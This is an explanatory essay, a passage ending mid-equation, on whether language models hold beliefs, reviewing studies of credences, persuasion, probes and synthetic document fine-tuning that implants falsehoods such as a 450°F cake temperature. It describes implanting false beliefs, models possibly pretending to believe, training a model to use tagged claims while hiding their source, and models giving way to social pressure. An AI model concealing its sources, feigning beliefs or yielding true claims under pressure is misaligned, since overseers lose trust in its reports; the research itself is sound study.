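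The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on four medical tasks. They asked for the probability and the diagnosis in separate conversations, so that neither could influence the other, and let the models decline to diagnose. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choices contained some information that the stated probability didn't. Including the choice reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama. The choices moved clearly in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly in the wrong direction in only one, Llama on fever in children.

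Yamin and colleagues describe passing both tests as closer to failing to disprove that a model holds its stated belief than to proving that it does. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs would also pass if it were sophisticated enough to act consistently with its false reports.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder build on these conditions. They assume that for each case the model has a hidden credence, z, between 0 and 1, and that every output is noisy evidence of it, so they don't treat any single answer as the belief. If they are right, some outputs should predict the others, which makes the interpretationist idea testable.

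They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model decides whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of a Werewolf game, in which players have secret roles, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

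Each case produced 16 outputs. Three were reports of likelihood: a numerical probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. For one of these, the prompt only asked what to do. For the other 12, it also gave the stakes, as a probability above which to act, as how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be relative to the other, or as a bet.

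The analysis starts with a training set of cases, from which the researchers estimate how each output depends on z. For a new case, they infer z from the three reports and predict the 13 decisions. They then do the reverse, inferring z from the decisions and predicting the reports. For a yes-or-no decision, they require the relationship to have this form:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

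Here a = 1 means yes, and logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The value of α affects how high the credence must be before the model usually says yes, and β determines how sharply its choices change as the credence rises.

Without some restriction like this, successful predictions would mean little, because a single number has unlimited decimal places and z could act as a row number in a lookup table, with 0.3127 standing for "screen the patient, refuse the first bet, accept the second". Requiring β to be positive prevents this, because a higher credence then has to make yes more likely on every decision. Neither more flexible curves nor a second hidden number made the predictions noticeably better.

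For example, suppose a model puts the probability of kidney disease at 25%. It then considers a bet that pays 2 points if the patient has the disease and costs 1 point otherwise. The average gain from accepting is

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25

so it should decline. If the bet pays 4 points, the average gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = +0.25, and it should accept. In general, a bet that pays r points is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(r + 1), which is 33.3% for the 2-point bet and 20% for the 4-point bet.

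Real models don't choose so cleanly, so the prediction is itself a probability. For kinds of decision that were absent from the training data, Smolin and Wilder use

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where τ is the break-even probability. With α = 0 and β = 3 (values chosen only for illustration), a model with a credence of 25% accepts the 2-point bet 23% of the time and the 4-point bet 70% of the time. With β = 10, those figures become 2% and 95%. If β were 0, the credence would make no difference to the bets, and there would be little reason to call it a belief.

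The method worked well for the most capable of the nine models. Its predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (the concordance), compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. Both figures were much lower for weaker models, whose choices followed the inferred credence only loosely.

The results for unfamiliar situations are more impressive. The researchers fitted the formula to two ways of presenting the stakes and tested it on the third, then did the same with domains, and then with both at once. Predictions remained highly accurate for the best models but got considerably worse for weaker ones. Someone who had seen a strong model make decisions only about werewolves and experiments, and never about a bet, could therefore predict quite well which bets it would accept on kidney patients. It is hard to see how separate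 habits would produce that.

For the best models, the stated numerical probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. Asking a strong model how likely something is therefore seems a good way to measure its credence, at least in these tasks.

Weaker models were also sensitive to how a choice was presented. They often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to recommend an action with the same stakes, though this difference largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weaker model may still have something like a degree of belief without holding it as an exact probability. On this view, a model that gives an event a 60% chance and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 could still have beliefs about the event.

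Their tests cover only one-off decisions about questions with two possible answers. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs, since the study is about prediction, not what belief is.

The study is also limited as evidence about the cake model, because its credences concern a particular patient or player described in the prompt, and the model reasons about that description before each answer. Its answers might agree because it works out much the same risk each time from the same details. An interpretationist can call that a belief, but it differs from a figure that training put into the weights. The study shows that strong models can act coherently on beliefs they work out from a prompt, which makes it more plausible that they can have beliefs at all, but it isn't evidence that any particular trained answer is a belief.

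### Credences that don't add up

A model's credences can guide its choices and still break the rules of probability. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 30% if he smokes and 10% if he doesn't, and thinks he is as likely to smoke as not. If it isn't told whether he smokes, it should put his risk at 20%. Yamin and colleagues ran checks of this kind and found that language models usually made much larger errors than a simple statistical program trained on the real data. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on these checks. The researchers think the stated credences could still be sincere, because someone can sincerely hold inconsistent beliefs.

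*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue, but that credences from separate conversations frequently conflict. This may be because two conversations can easily start on different lines of reasoning. In an experiment with split runs, Smolin and Wilder found that the starting line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case.

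Philosophers who think of belief in terms of probability also have rules for how evidence should change it. If E is evidence and H a hypothesis, E supports H when P(H | E) > P(H), counts against it when P(H | E) < P(H), and is irrelevant when the two are equal. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old, follow these rules. The researchers gave both models science, trivia and maths questions with various kinds of evidence, and recorded each model's answer and confidence.

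Good evidence raised confidence, as it should. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence rose from 92.5% to 98.6%. Irrelevant passages lowered it to 86.1%, though they should have had no effect. Misleading evidence had inconsistent effects. On maths problems, misleading working raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence from 74% to 93%, even though its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

That last result is less damaging than it looks, because the stated confidence applies to whichever answer the model gives. If the misleading working led the model to a new answer, it may have become confident in that answer and lost all confidence in the old one, as the rules require of somebody who trusts the working. A proper test would track the model's credence in the same answer before and after it sees the working. Some of the irrelevant passages may have seemed relevant, because they came from the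 same collection of questions. Passages from a completely different collection changed the models' confidence less. Kim and colleagues say their results don't settle whether language models have beliefs.

More recently, *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models answering without reasoning first still can't reliably update to the right credence, even in a simple artificial setting. This is a good reason not to think of language models as perfect reasoners about probability, but people aren't perfect at it either, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs.

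### Claims that models can be talked out of

People hold on to some beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them, because so many of their other beliefs depend on them. Most people who hear a clever proof that 2 + 2 = 5 assume it contains a mistake. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) examined whether language models hold on to any claims in this way. It used five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

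The researchers tested eight models in late 2025 and eight newer ones in February 2026. In each conversation, they put the model under sustained pressure by appealing to its relationship with the user and raising general doubts about whether a language model can know anything, neither of which was evidence against the claim itself. Every model gave way in some conversations, and the older ones usually did so within three to eight turns. Some of the newer models resisted the social appeals and lasted longer, but eventually gave in to arguments about their own knowledge.

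A model counted as "giving way" if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement about the truth in at least one of five attempts. The study therefore shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. It also groups together two different results. A model that declines to say whether the Earth is round because it can't prove that any of its knowledge is reliable has become a philosophical sceptic, which is different from coming to believe that the Earth is flat.

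Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models didn't treat these claims as core beliefs under the conditions of the test. They don't conclude that the models had no beliefs, and their results wouldn't show that. People often give up ordinary beliefs, and on Helton's view the ability to do so is part of what makes them beliefs. The models mostly kept their position until they ran out of replies, then withdrew it. That is odd for a core belief, but it is roughly how someone who gives arguments too much weight would treat an ordinary belief. The researchers didn't put people through the same conversations, so we don't know how many people would have kept their position.

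The models might also have been pretending. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they couldn't exclude answers in which a model pretended without saying so. After GPT-4o accepted that the Earth was flat, it described ships shrinking into the distance without dipping below the horizon. It might have been drawing consequences from a new belief or describing an imaginary flat Earth.

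Combining this experiment with Smolin and Wilder's approach would help. After a model agrees that 2 + 2 = 5, a researcher could ask it in the same conversation how much two $2 coffees cost in total. If it answers $4, it probably still believes that 2 + 2 = 4 and has changed only what it says.

*Do Words Reflect Beliefs?* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from changes of position. The researchers gave 12 models 19 statements about economic policy, then arguments for and against each one. They labelled a model's original stance a true belief if the model kept it, and pretending if the model changed it. When the models weren't told to play a role, the left-leaning ones kept their stance about 48% of the time and the right-leaning ones about 58%.

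They also told the models to answer as a left-wing or right-wing person. The stances the models kept when argued against pointed consistently in one direction on 58% to 95% of the topics, depending on the model. A model could hold firm on one topic, such as healthcare, but not on another, such as taxation.

The labels are questionable. By this standard, all of a lookup table's beliefs would be genuine because it never changes its stance, while a person who changed her mind after hearing a good argument would only have been pretending to hold her earlier view. The quality of the arguments also matters, because someone who holds a belief can reject a bad argument against it or be persuaded by a good one. At least some of the arguments were little more than rhetorical questions.

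The study's measure of uncertainty is more informative. The researchers asked a model for its view several times, grouped the replies by meaning, and calculated how widely they were spread. When a stance labelled as pretending was compared with one labelled as true, the pretending one scored higher 78% of the time in the best case. So models that gave varied answers when asked again were also more likely to change position under argument. Either a weakly held view or no view at all could explain both behaviours.

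### Belief inside the model and the question of consciousness

These behavioural tests cannot answer Block's objection, which is about how a system produces its behaviour. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues looked at the processing directly in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested for HOT-3, one of the possible signs of consciousness in artificial systems that Butlin and colleagues (2023) derived from scientific theories of consciousness. A system with HOT-3 has a general way of forming beliefs and choosing actions based on them, and is strongly disposed to update those beliefs by monitoring its own states.

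The researchers asked two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, questions that came with a conflicting claim, such as the claim that the capital of France is New York. As the model reasoned, they copied its internal activations into a separate run of the same model, which then generated text. If the text mentioned Paris, they took the activations to contain a representation of Paris. They called the strength of each representation over the whole response its "belief dominance". They then subtracted the wrong answer's score from the correct answer's, so a positive difference favours the correct answer.

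In Gemma, the median difference was 0.45 when the question stood alone. It fell to 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer in passing, and to −0.35 when the prompt asserted it. Llama showed the same pattern, although the correct answer stayed ahead. This bears on the contrast between belief and association, because mentioning a word should be enough to trigger an association, yet asserting the wrong answer had a much larger effect than mentioning it.

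The researchers also strengthened the representation of the losing candidate. On the factual questions, this shifted the model's relative preference between the two answers in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires this kind of effect, although a shift in preference did not necessarily change the final answer.

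These are beliefs only in a thin sense, because a model can represent Paris without taking it to be true that Paris is the capital of France. For example, a model that writes "it certainly isn't New York" may represent New York quite strongly. Averaging over the whole response reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The evidence for self-monitoring is weaker. After seeing 30 labelled examples, the models predicted whether their own belief dominance on a new question was low, medium or high. They were right 42% to 54% of the time on factual questions, where guessing would give 33%. On a harder task about what pronouns refer to, Llama did barely better than chance. Altering Gemma's internal state without changing the prompt changed its predictions, so it wasn't relying on the text alone. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave open how a model would use such monitoring to revise its beliefs,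 which HOT-3 requires.

They state that fully satisfying the indicator wouldn't prove a model conscious, and they describe their findings as being about information processing, not experience. What the findings imply about consciousness depends on one's theory of it. Each indicator a model satisfies should make consciousness seem somewhat more likely to people who think the right organisation of processing is enough for it, but not to people who think it requires, for instance, a living body. Belief in Smolin and Wilder's sense doesn't require consciousness, so a model could pass their test without any experience of believing.

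## Does fine-tuning implant a belief or only an answer?

Strong models can reason coherently from a patient's details in a prompt, but that is little evidence of how they use a figure learned in training. To study such figures, researchers deliberately train a model on a false one, so they know that the model used to answer differently and which texts changed its answer.

Slocum and colleagues did this with 24 false claims, including the one about cakes, to measure "belief depth", or how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They checked whether the model uses the claim in other tasks (generality), whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether its activations represent the claim the way they represent known truths.

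### Three ways to implant a falsehood

The claims differed in how badly they clashed with what the model already knew.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in August 2022 (they rejected it) |
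| After knowledge cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

A model's training data ends at its knowledge cutoff, so nothing in the original training contradicts a claim about later events. The cake claim counts as egregious. Each claim also came with a supporting story. In the cake story, professional bakers use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and add olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter.

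The team compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The simplest was a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 of these, and the team kept the one that worked best. Another method, mechanistic editing, changes selected weights directly. The team used AlphaEdit, which finds what the model computes for a subject such as "the optimal temperature for baking cakes" and links it to 450°F instead of 350°F.

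The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which the team adapted from work that Wang and colleagues published in April 2025. A language model proposes types of document, then specific documents of each type, and then writes and revises them. Generating 40,000 documents, which average about 500 tokens each and total about 20 million, cost about $80 per claim. Safety researchers would like to use the method to replace dangerous information a model has learned with plausible falsehoods, among other things. That won't work if the model only repeats the falsehood and still relies on the original information.

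Mechanistic editing did poorly on nearly everything. It often implanted only one part of a story, or one consequence of it. Because it ties one phrase to another, it comes closest to installing a bare association directly, and its effects were as narrow as one would expect from an association. The comparison is a little unfair because AlphaEdit, the editing method used, works on single-sentence facts, so each story had to be split up.

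### Where the claim turns up

The prompted and fine-tuned models both applied most of the claims in tasks that didn't mention them, although they applied the egregious claims less often in practical tasks such as writing code. Models trained on the false law of gravity even changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false story or the true one. The team left out answers that the judge found ambiguous, so each score is the share of the remaining answers that fit the false story. Suppose that out of 100 estimates of bakery costs, 30 rely on the false figure of 450°F, 10 rely on 350°F and 60 mention neither. The score is then 75%, even though fewer than a third of the estimates use the false figure.

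An answer can also mention a claim without depending on it. One of the subtle falsehoods is that traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, supposedly a 2018 discovery by a Dr Elena Marconi. A user asked for an estimate of the tuition income from degrees that combine psychology with finance. The fine-tuned model used the discovery to explain why such degrees had multiplied, and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited the discovery but estimated $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from the edited model, which ignored it. Each estimate comes from a single transcript, so the gap may be due to chance. But an interpretationist would want to know whether the claim changed the estimate, and a judge that looks for signs of the false story may not detect this.

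Fine-tuned models also mentioned their claims in answers to unrelated questions. One model had learned that a drug called Relyvrio did well in trials and won unanimous backing from an advisory committee. When a user asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, its answer mentioned Relyvrio. Someone who believes something about a drug doesn't usually mention it in careers advice, so this looks more like an association that is triggered too easily than a belief. It could also inflate the generality scores, because a model that mentions its claim everywhere will also mention it where it is relevant.

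Slocum and colleagues greatly reduced these stray mentions by mixing in ordinary web pages and by starting every synthetic document with a short tag that the model wasn't trained to predict. The model then learned to raise the subject mostly after the tag. These changes did little harm to the other scores, so stray mentions can't explain all of the generality.

The effect of training may also weaken on questions less like the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political shift was smaller on questions less similar in meaning to the training material, but it still affected how they handled a test for gender bias.

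### The same answer from paraphrases and from varied documents

An appendix experiment in *Believe It or Not* is more informative about association and belief than the paper's headline comparison. It kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only how varied they were. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description of the false story. At the other, they came from many different prompts and included many kinds of text.

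Varying the training documents made little difference to how models answered direct questions about the claim, but it strongly affected whether the claim influenced related tasks and reasoning. Two models can therefore be about equally reliable at answering "450°F" when asked for a cake temperature, while only one of them may use the figure for anything else. Because both models were trained on the same claim and the same number of documents, this is one of the cleanest contrasts so far between a learned association and something more.

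A plausible explanation is that the model learns different things from the two sets of documents. It can predict the next word in a paraphrase by learning a few recurring sentences. A mock repair manual, a bakery's safety notice and a chef's memoir share no such sentences, but all become easier to predict if the model can use the temperature itself. Slocum and colleagues think that varied documents force the model to connect the claim with what it already knows.

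The best evidence that varied documents build more than a large collection of separate habits comes from settings the documents didn't cover. The models trained only on English documents gave answers that were just as false in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Although they trained on prose, they also used the claims in tasks involving tools and code. Surrounding a question with up to ten unrelated clauses, which can defeat shallow fine-tuning, made no difference.

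There is no evidence of a sharp point at which an association becomes a belief. Models usually began to agree with the false claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and agreement kept growing after that for the least plausible claims. For one egregious claim about a programming convention, training many times on the same 2,000 documents produced 50% agreement on open-ended questions, while the same amount of training on 40,000 different documents produced 80%.

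### A few hundred first-person reactions

Narrower training data can also have broad effects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* starts from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, how they cope, what they notice and how they explain events.

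The researchers trained ten models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion weights, on about 343 short replies to everyday events such as a late bus. The replies gave only immediate reactions, all written from one of six core beliefs: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, incapable or capable. The researchers then gave the models new situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The analysis covered 60 of these items, which were about topics absent from the training, such as coping and memory. Depending on the model, the reply that matched the trained belief was chosen on 31% to 41% of items, up from 16.7%.

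Training on emotionally neutral replies didn't reproduce the effect. The effect was also partly specific to the trained belief, not just a general shift towards negative or positive replies. When a model picked a reply with the same tone as its trained belief, the reply matched that exact belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" even more than choices of "unlovable".

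The way the researchers measured a choice weakens these results. The models didn't write anything. For each reply r in context c, the researchers calculated the average log-probability of its tokens,

score(r | c) = (1/|r|) · Σₜ log p(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

and counted the reply with the highest score as the choice. Training could raise that score simply by making self-critical sentences more probable everywhere. To check, the researchers subtracted the score that each reply received after a neutral opening. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief over the others. Most of it, then, had nothing to do with the situation in the question. People who think they are incapable may think so in nearly every situation, so a belief remains possible, but the inventory is much weaker evidence for it than the headline numbers suggest.

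The behavioural results are more convincing. When "I don't know" was an option, models trained as incapable chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained as capable, on factual questions that both got right when they had to answer. The training data included complaints about buses but no factual questions, so the difference is hard to explain by word association alone.

But putting the belief in the prompt reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The models may therefore have already learned from human writing how someone with low self-belief talks and acts, and the training may have selected that character instead of creating it. Hardly anyone writes as someone who bakes cakes at 450°F, so training had no such character to select in the cake model. That might explain why a few hundred replies were enough for low self-belief, while the cake belief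 took thousands of documents.

### Could the model be pretending?

A model can pass many tests of belief by pretending. Slocum and colleagues gave an ordinary model a false story, told it that the story was false, and instructed it to answer as if the story were true. The model did well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, so a high score on such tests can't distinguish belief from pretence. The generality tests have much the same problem, because prompted models did about as well on them as fine-tuned ones.

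The robustness tests show a clearer difference between prompted and fine-tuned models. In one test, the model is told that it has just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Prompted models often dropped the false claim, while most fine-tuned models hardly changed their answers. Asked about the Kansas vote, the prompted model said the amendment had failed, while the fine-tuned one repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false claim over four turns, and the fine-tuned models often argued back using details from the false story.

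This only partly answers the objection. A model that simply follows instructions will stop pretending when asked what it actually believes, because that request cancels the instruction to pretend. The fine-tuned model has no such instruction in its prompt. If training had taught it to play somebody who thinks cakes bake at 450°F, it might keep playing that part even when asked what it actually believes.

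A better test put models in situations where the false answer would do real harm, which their safety training should discourage. For the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff, the model told to pretend gave the false answer much less often than the fine-tuned one. Nobody had told it to stop pretending, so the difference is harder to explain as obedience. This is evidence against the idea that the fine-tuned model was pretending, but it could still have been answering out of habit. A model that produced "450°F" automatically would do so even when the answer was dangerous, because a habitual answer doesn't depend on its consequences.

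The team also trained models to pretend. Every training conversation began by stating that the story was false and that the assistant must act as though it were true. When the researchers removed that instruction, the models no longer gave the false answers. At least this kind of learned pretence depends on the instruction, whereas the effects of synthetic documents appear without one. Pretence therefore seems a weak explanation for the results on the more plausible claims, though it remains unclear how much of those results is habit.

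Smith and colleagues are more cautious. They think that what looks like an implanted belief could still be role-play, or that the model's answers could vary with context, and that checking for an implanted belief is about as hard as checking whether an unmodified model believes something. Even when we know that a claim came from fine-tuning, we may not know how the model uses it.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model to believe any claim that appeared inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of falsehoods, each with its own tag, and counted a success only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag as its source. On simple questions about new claims, the success rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. But the claims held up less well under push-back than those taught by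 ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning.

They then rewarded the model directly for using the claim without mentioning the tag. Scores rose on several tests, but Sutradhar and Roger say this training makes the scores harder to trust. A model trained this way could come to treat the claim as its own knowledge, or it could just learn not to mention where the claim came from.

### Gravity as a half-believed law

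Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two masses as F = Gm₁m₂/r². The implanted version is F = Gm₁m₂/r³, so doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. It would also make stable planetary orbits impossible, so it conflicts with much of the text a language model is trained on.

The model that learned this law used it to solve physics problems, as a believer would. But when someone showed it a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false.

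A dispositionalist can describe this as a state between believing and not believing, like Schwitzgebel's case of the person who professes equality. A representationalist would suspect two separate states: a newly learned formula that the model uses to produce answers, and older knowledge of physics that still lets it recognise a mistake. On either view, it would be misleading to say simply that the model believes in inverse-cube gravity. Physics problems alone would not have revealed the conflict.

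Other egregious claims showed similar weaknesses. Models rarely agreed with egregious falsehoods when the team gave them the full true story and the full false one and asked which was more likely. In some cases, models found more errors in a text if they were told that another model had written it. A claim's plausibility, measured by the probability that the original model gave to the false option on multiple-choice questions, accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in most later scores. This measure predicted those scores much better than asking the model how plausible the claim was.

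The cake claim also belongs to this grade, but it sometimes held up, which is not typical of the group. More thinking didn't reliably make Qwen3-32B give up the false claims, even when the prompt told it to look for contradictions, and it changed its position in at most about 10% of its reasoning. The tests stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model had started repeating itself. That is short by current standards, so the result may not apply to models that have learned to reason for longer.

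Contrary evidence from an apparently reliable source had a much bigger effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned the true story, fine-tuned models gave the false answer far less often. Ordinary models moved towards the falsehood by a comparable amount, for most kinds of claim, when the search returned the false story. Implanted claims and genuine knowledge were therefore about equally easy to override, which supports the view that they are similar but also suggests that neither is very firm.

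### Labelling the documents as false

If a model learned from its training documents as a reader does, the documents' trustworthiness would matter. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were untrue. The notices made training less effective at implanting egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Labelling each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" didn't help either.

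The models could understand the notices, since they easily pointed out the warning when asked whether the documents were reliable. During training, they either didn't use this ability or used it and absorbed the claim anyway. Replacing real experts with invented ones, or removing the experts altogether, also made no difference. It did matter that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly.

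This test comes close to separating assertion from conditioning, and for plausible claims the result looks like conditioning. The test isn't perfect, because the hundreds of words below the notice at the top still assert the claim, whereas a true denial would contradict the claim in the sentence itself. In line with Mandelbaum's warning, a claim that entered the weights through something like conditioning could also still guide inference.

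The training can also affect more than the claim it targets. Sutradhar and Roger asked models "Is Hogwarts real or fictional?" and similar questions about 24 real things and other fictional ones, then compared the probability of "real" for each group. After ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning on one false claim, models lost much of their ability to tell the groups apart. Acquiring one mistaken belief shouldn't do that to a person. Part of what looks like belief in the chosen claim may therefore be a general loss of the ability to tell fact from fiction.

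### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe might seem to offer a way around all these arguments about behaviour. The usual kind takes the list of numbers h that a model computes at one layer while processing a statement, and gives the statement a probability of being true:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b using statements that people have labelled true or false. The probe finds a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. If it places "cakes bake at 450°F" on the true side, the implanted claim resembles known truths in at least that respect.

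Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on 200 statements about things like whether a particular airline counts as a company. They counted it a success when the probe labelled the implanted claim true and the original fact false. Fine-tuned models did well except on the most egregious claims, but so did the prompted models, which often abandoned their claims under scrutiny. The prompt may briefly change what the model takes to be true, or the probe may detect something else, such as which answer suits the conversation, and the probe's label alone can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

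A probe's output also depends on how a statement is presented. When the team applied the same probes to chat transcripts instead of multiple-choice questions, the probes labelled many of the false claims true even in the original model, which had never been trained on those claims. Levinstein and Herrmann had found that older probes failed when the word "not" was added to a statement. Newer probes work on more kinds of sentence, but a change of format can still cause errors.

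The team therefore ran a harder test. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to find any single direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths, then tested whether it could classify the last topic. They included implanted truths so that the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic training. It identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

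Passing this test is fairly good evidence that a claim looks like ordinary knowledge, at least to a simple probe at that layer. Failing it is harder to interpret. The team broke the probe's direction down into more recognisable features. Some responded to falsehoods and conspiracy theories, some to hypothetical questions, and some to whether things were normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have been detecting that difference. This would not necessarily show a lack of belief, since people can firmly believe something and remember that it surprised them.

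Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief inside the models. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words those activations would make more likely in the output, and measured how strongly "false", "wrong" and similar words showed up. These words appeared when the original Qwen3-8B processed a false claim. They were largely absent when models fine-tuned on that claim processed it, but still appeared when those models processed a different false claim, so fine-tuning hadn't simply removed the models' ability to register that something was false.

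That comparison has a flaw. The original model wouldn't write the false answers itself, so it had to read them in text from another model, and a model might react differently to another model's mistake than to its own words. The results were similar when models only read the prompt, which makes the flaw less serious.

Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires an intervention, so even a perfect probe wouldn't meet it. Slocum and colleagues read the truth direction in their models but didn't steer the models against it to see whether the oven code changed. In the study of first-person reactions, researchers did try a similar intervention. They found the direction in which training on immediate reactions had moved a model's activations, and added it to a model without that training. At best, this moved choices on the other kinds of question towards the same belief by 30% to 60% as much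 as training had. This is evidence that beliefs about the self share an internal cause, though it relies on the same scores that shrank so much once the researchers allowed for the general probability of each reply.

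## Why does a trained answer persist, and how does that differ from revising a belief?

If someone tries to repair the cake model by training it on correct recipes, it might switch to 350°F or keep answering 450°F. Either result might just follow from the way training changes weights, though switching can look like a change of mind and not switching can look like stubbornness.

### What revising a belief involves

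Theories of belief revision mostly describe how beliefs ought to change, not what happens in anyone's head. For credences, the standard norm is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* covers the version that uses logarithms of odds, in which updating becomes addition:

ln [P(H | E) / P(¬H | E)] = ln [P(H) / P(¬H)] + ln [P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H)]

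Here H is a hypothesis, ¬H is its denial and E is the evidence. The first term on the right is the starting point, and the last term is the strength of the evidence. That strength depends on how much more likely E is if H is true than if H is false.

Suppose a baker is 95% confident that cakes bake at 450°F, thinks the only alternative is 350°F, and then opens a cookbook that says 350°F. If the book is nine times as likely to say 350°F when 350°F is right as when 450°F is right, the baker's log odds for 450°F should fall by ln 9, from 2.94 to 0.75, which lowers their confidence to 68%.

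Someone can follow this rule and still hardly change their view. In a worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare, one person in 15,000 has Marfan syndrome, and a certain eye feature is ten times as common in people with the syndrome as in people without it. Seeing the feature in someone multiplies the odds that they have the syndrome by ten, but only to about 1 in 1,500.

Logicians have a separate theory for beliefs that people simply hold or don't hold. It is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory treats a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that already includes everything that follows from them. Nobody is that good at logic, so K is better understood as what the person is committed to believing. Revising K by a new sentence p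 gives a new set, K∗p, and the main requirements are:

- **Success:** K∗p contains p, so the person accepts the new information.
- **Consistency:** K∗p contains no contradiction, unless p is itself contradictory.
- **Inclusion and vacuity:** K∗p contains nothing beyond K, p and what follows from them together. If p doesn't conflict with K, nothing in K has to go.

These rules are meant to change a person's beliefs as little as possible. If p conflicts with K, the person first gives up enough to stop believing that p is false, and then adds p. A baker who believed that cakes bake at 450°F and learns that they bake at 350°F should give up the old temperature and any repair budget that depended on it, but keep believing that hotter ovens wear out sooner. Gärdenfors proposed that when people have to give up a belief, they should choose the one that explains least, so the baker should give up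 a single estimate before a general fact about ovens.

Even these rules are open to dispute. Success is the most controversial, because a reasonable person would reject some claims as too implausible, such as the claim that cakes bake at 4,000°F. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, mentions work by Kelly showing that strict forms of minimal change can greatly restrict what someone can learn.

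### What a training step does

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't apply any of these norms. It makes the training text more probable, and the size of each update depends on how wrong the model's prediction was. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's scores for the possible next tokens as π − p, where π is the predicted probabilities and p is the target probabilities. No term in that calculation represents how reliable the text is or what else would be true if the text were right.

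The difference shows up even in a toy model that chooses between two answers, A (450°F) and B (350°F). It has a single trainable number, d, and the probability of A is

p = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

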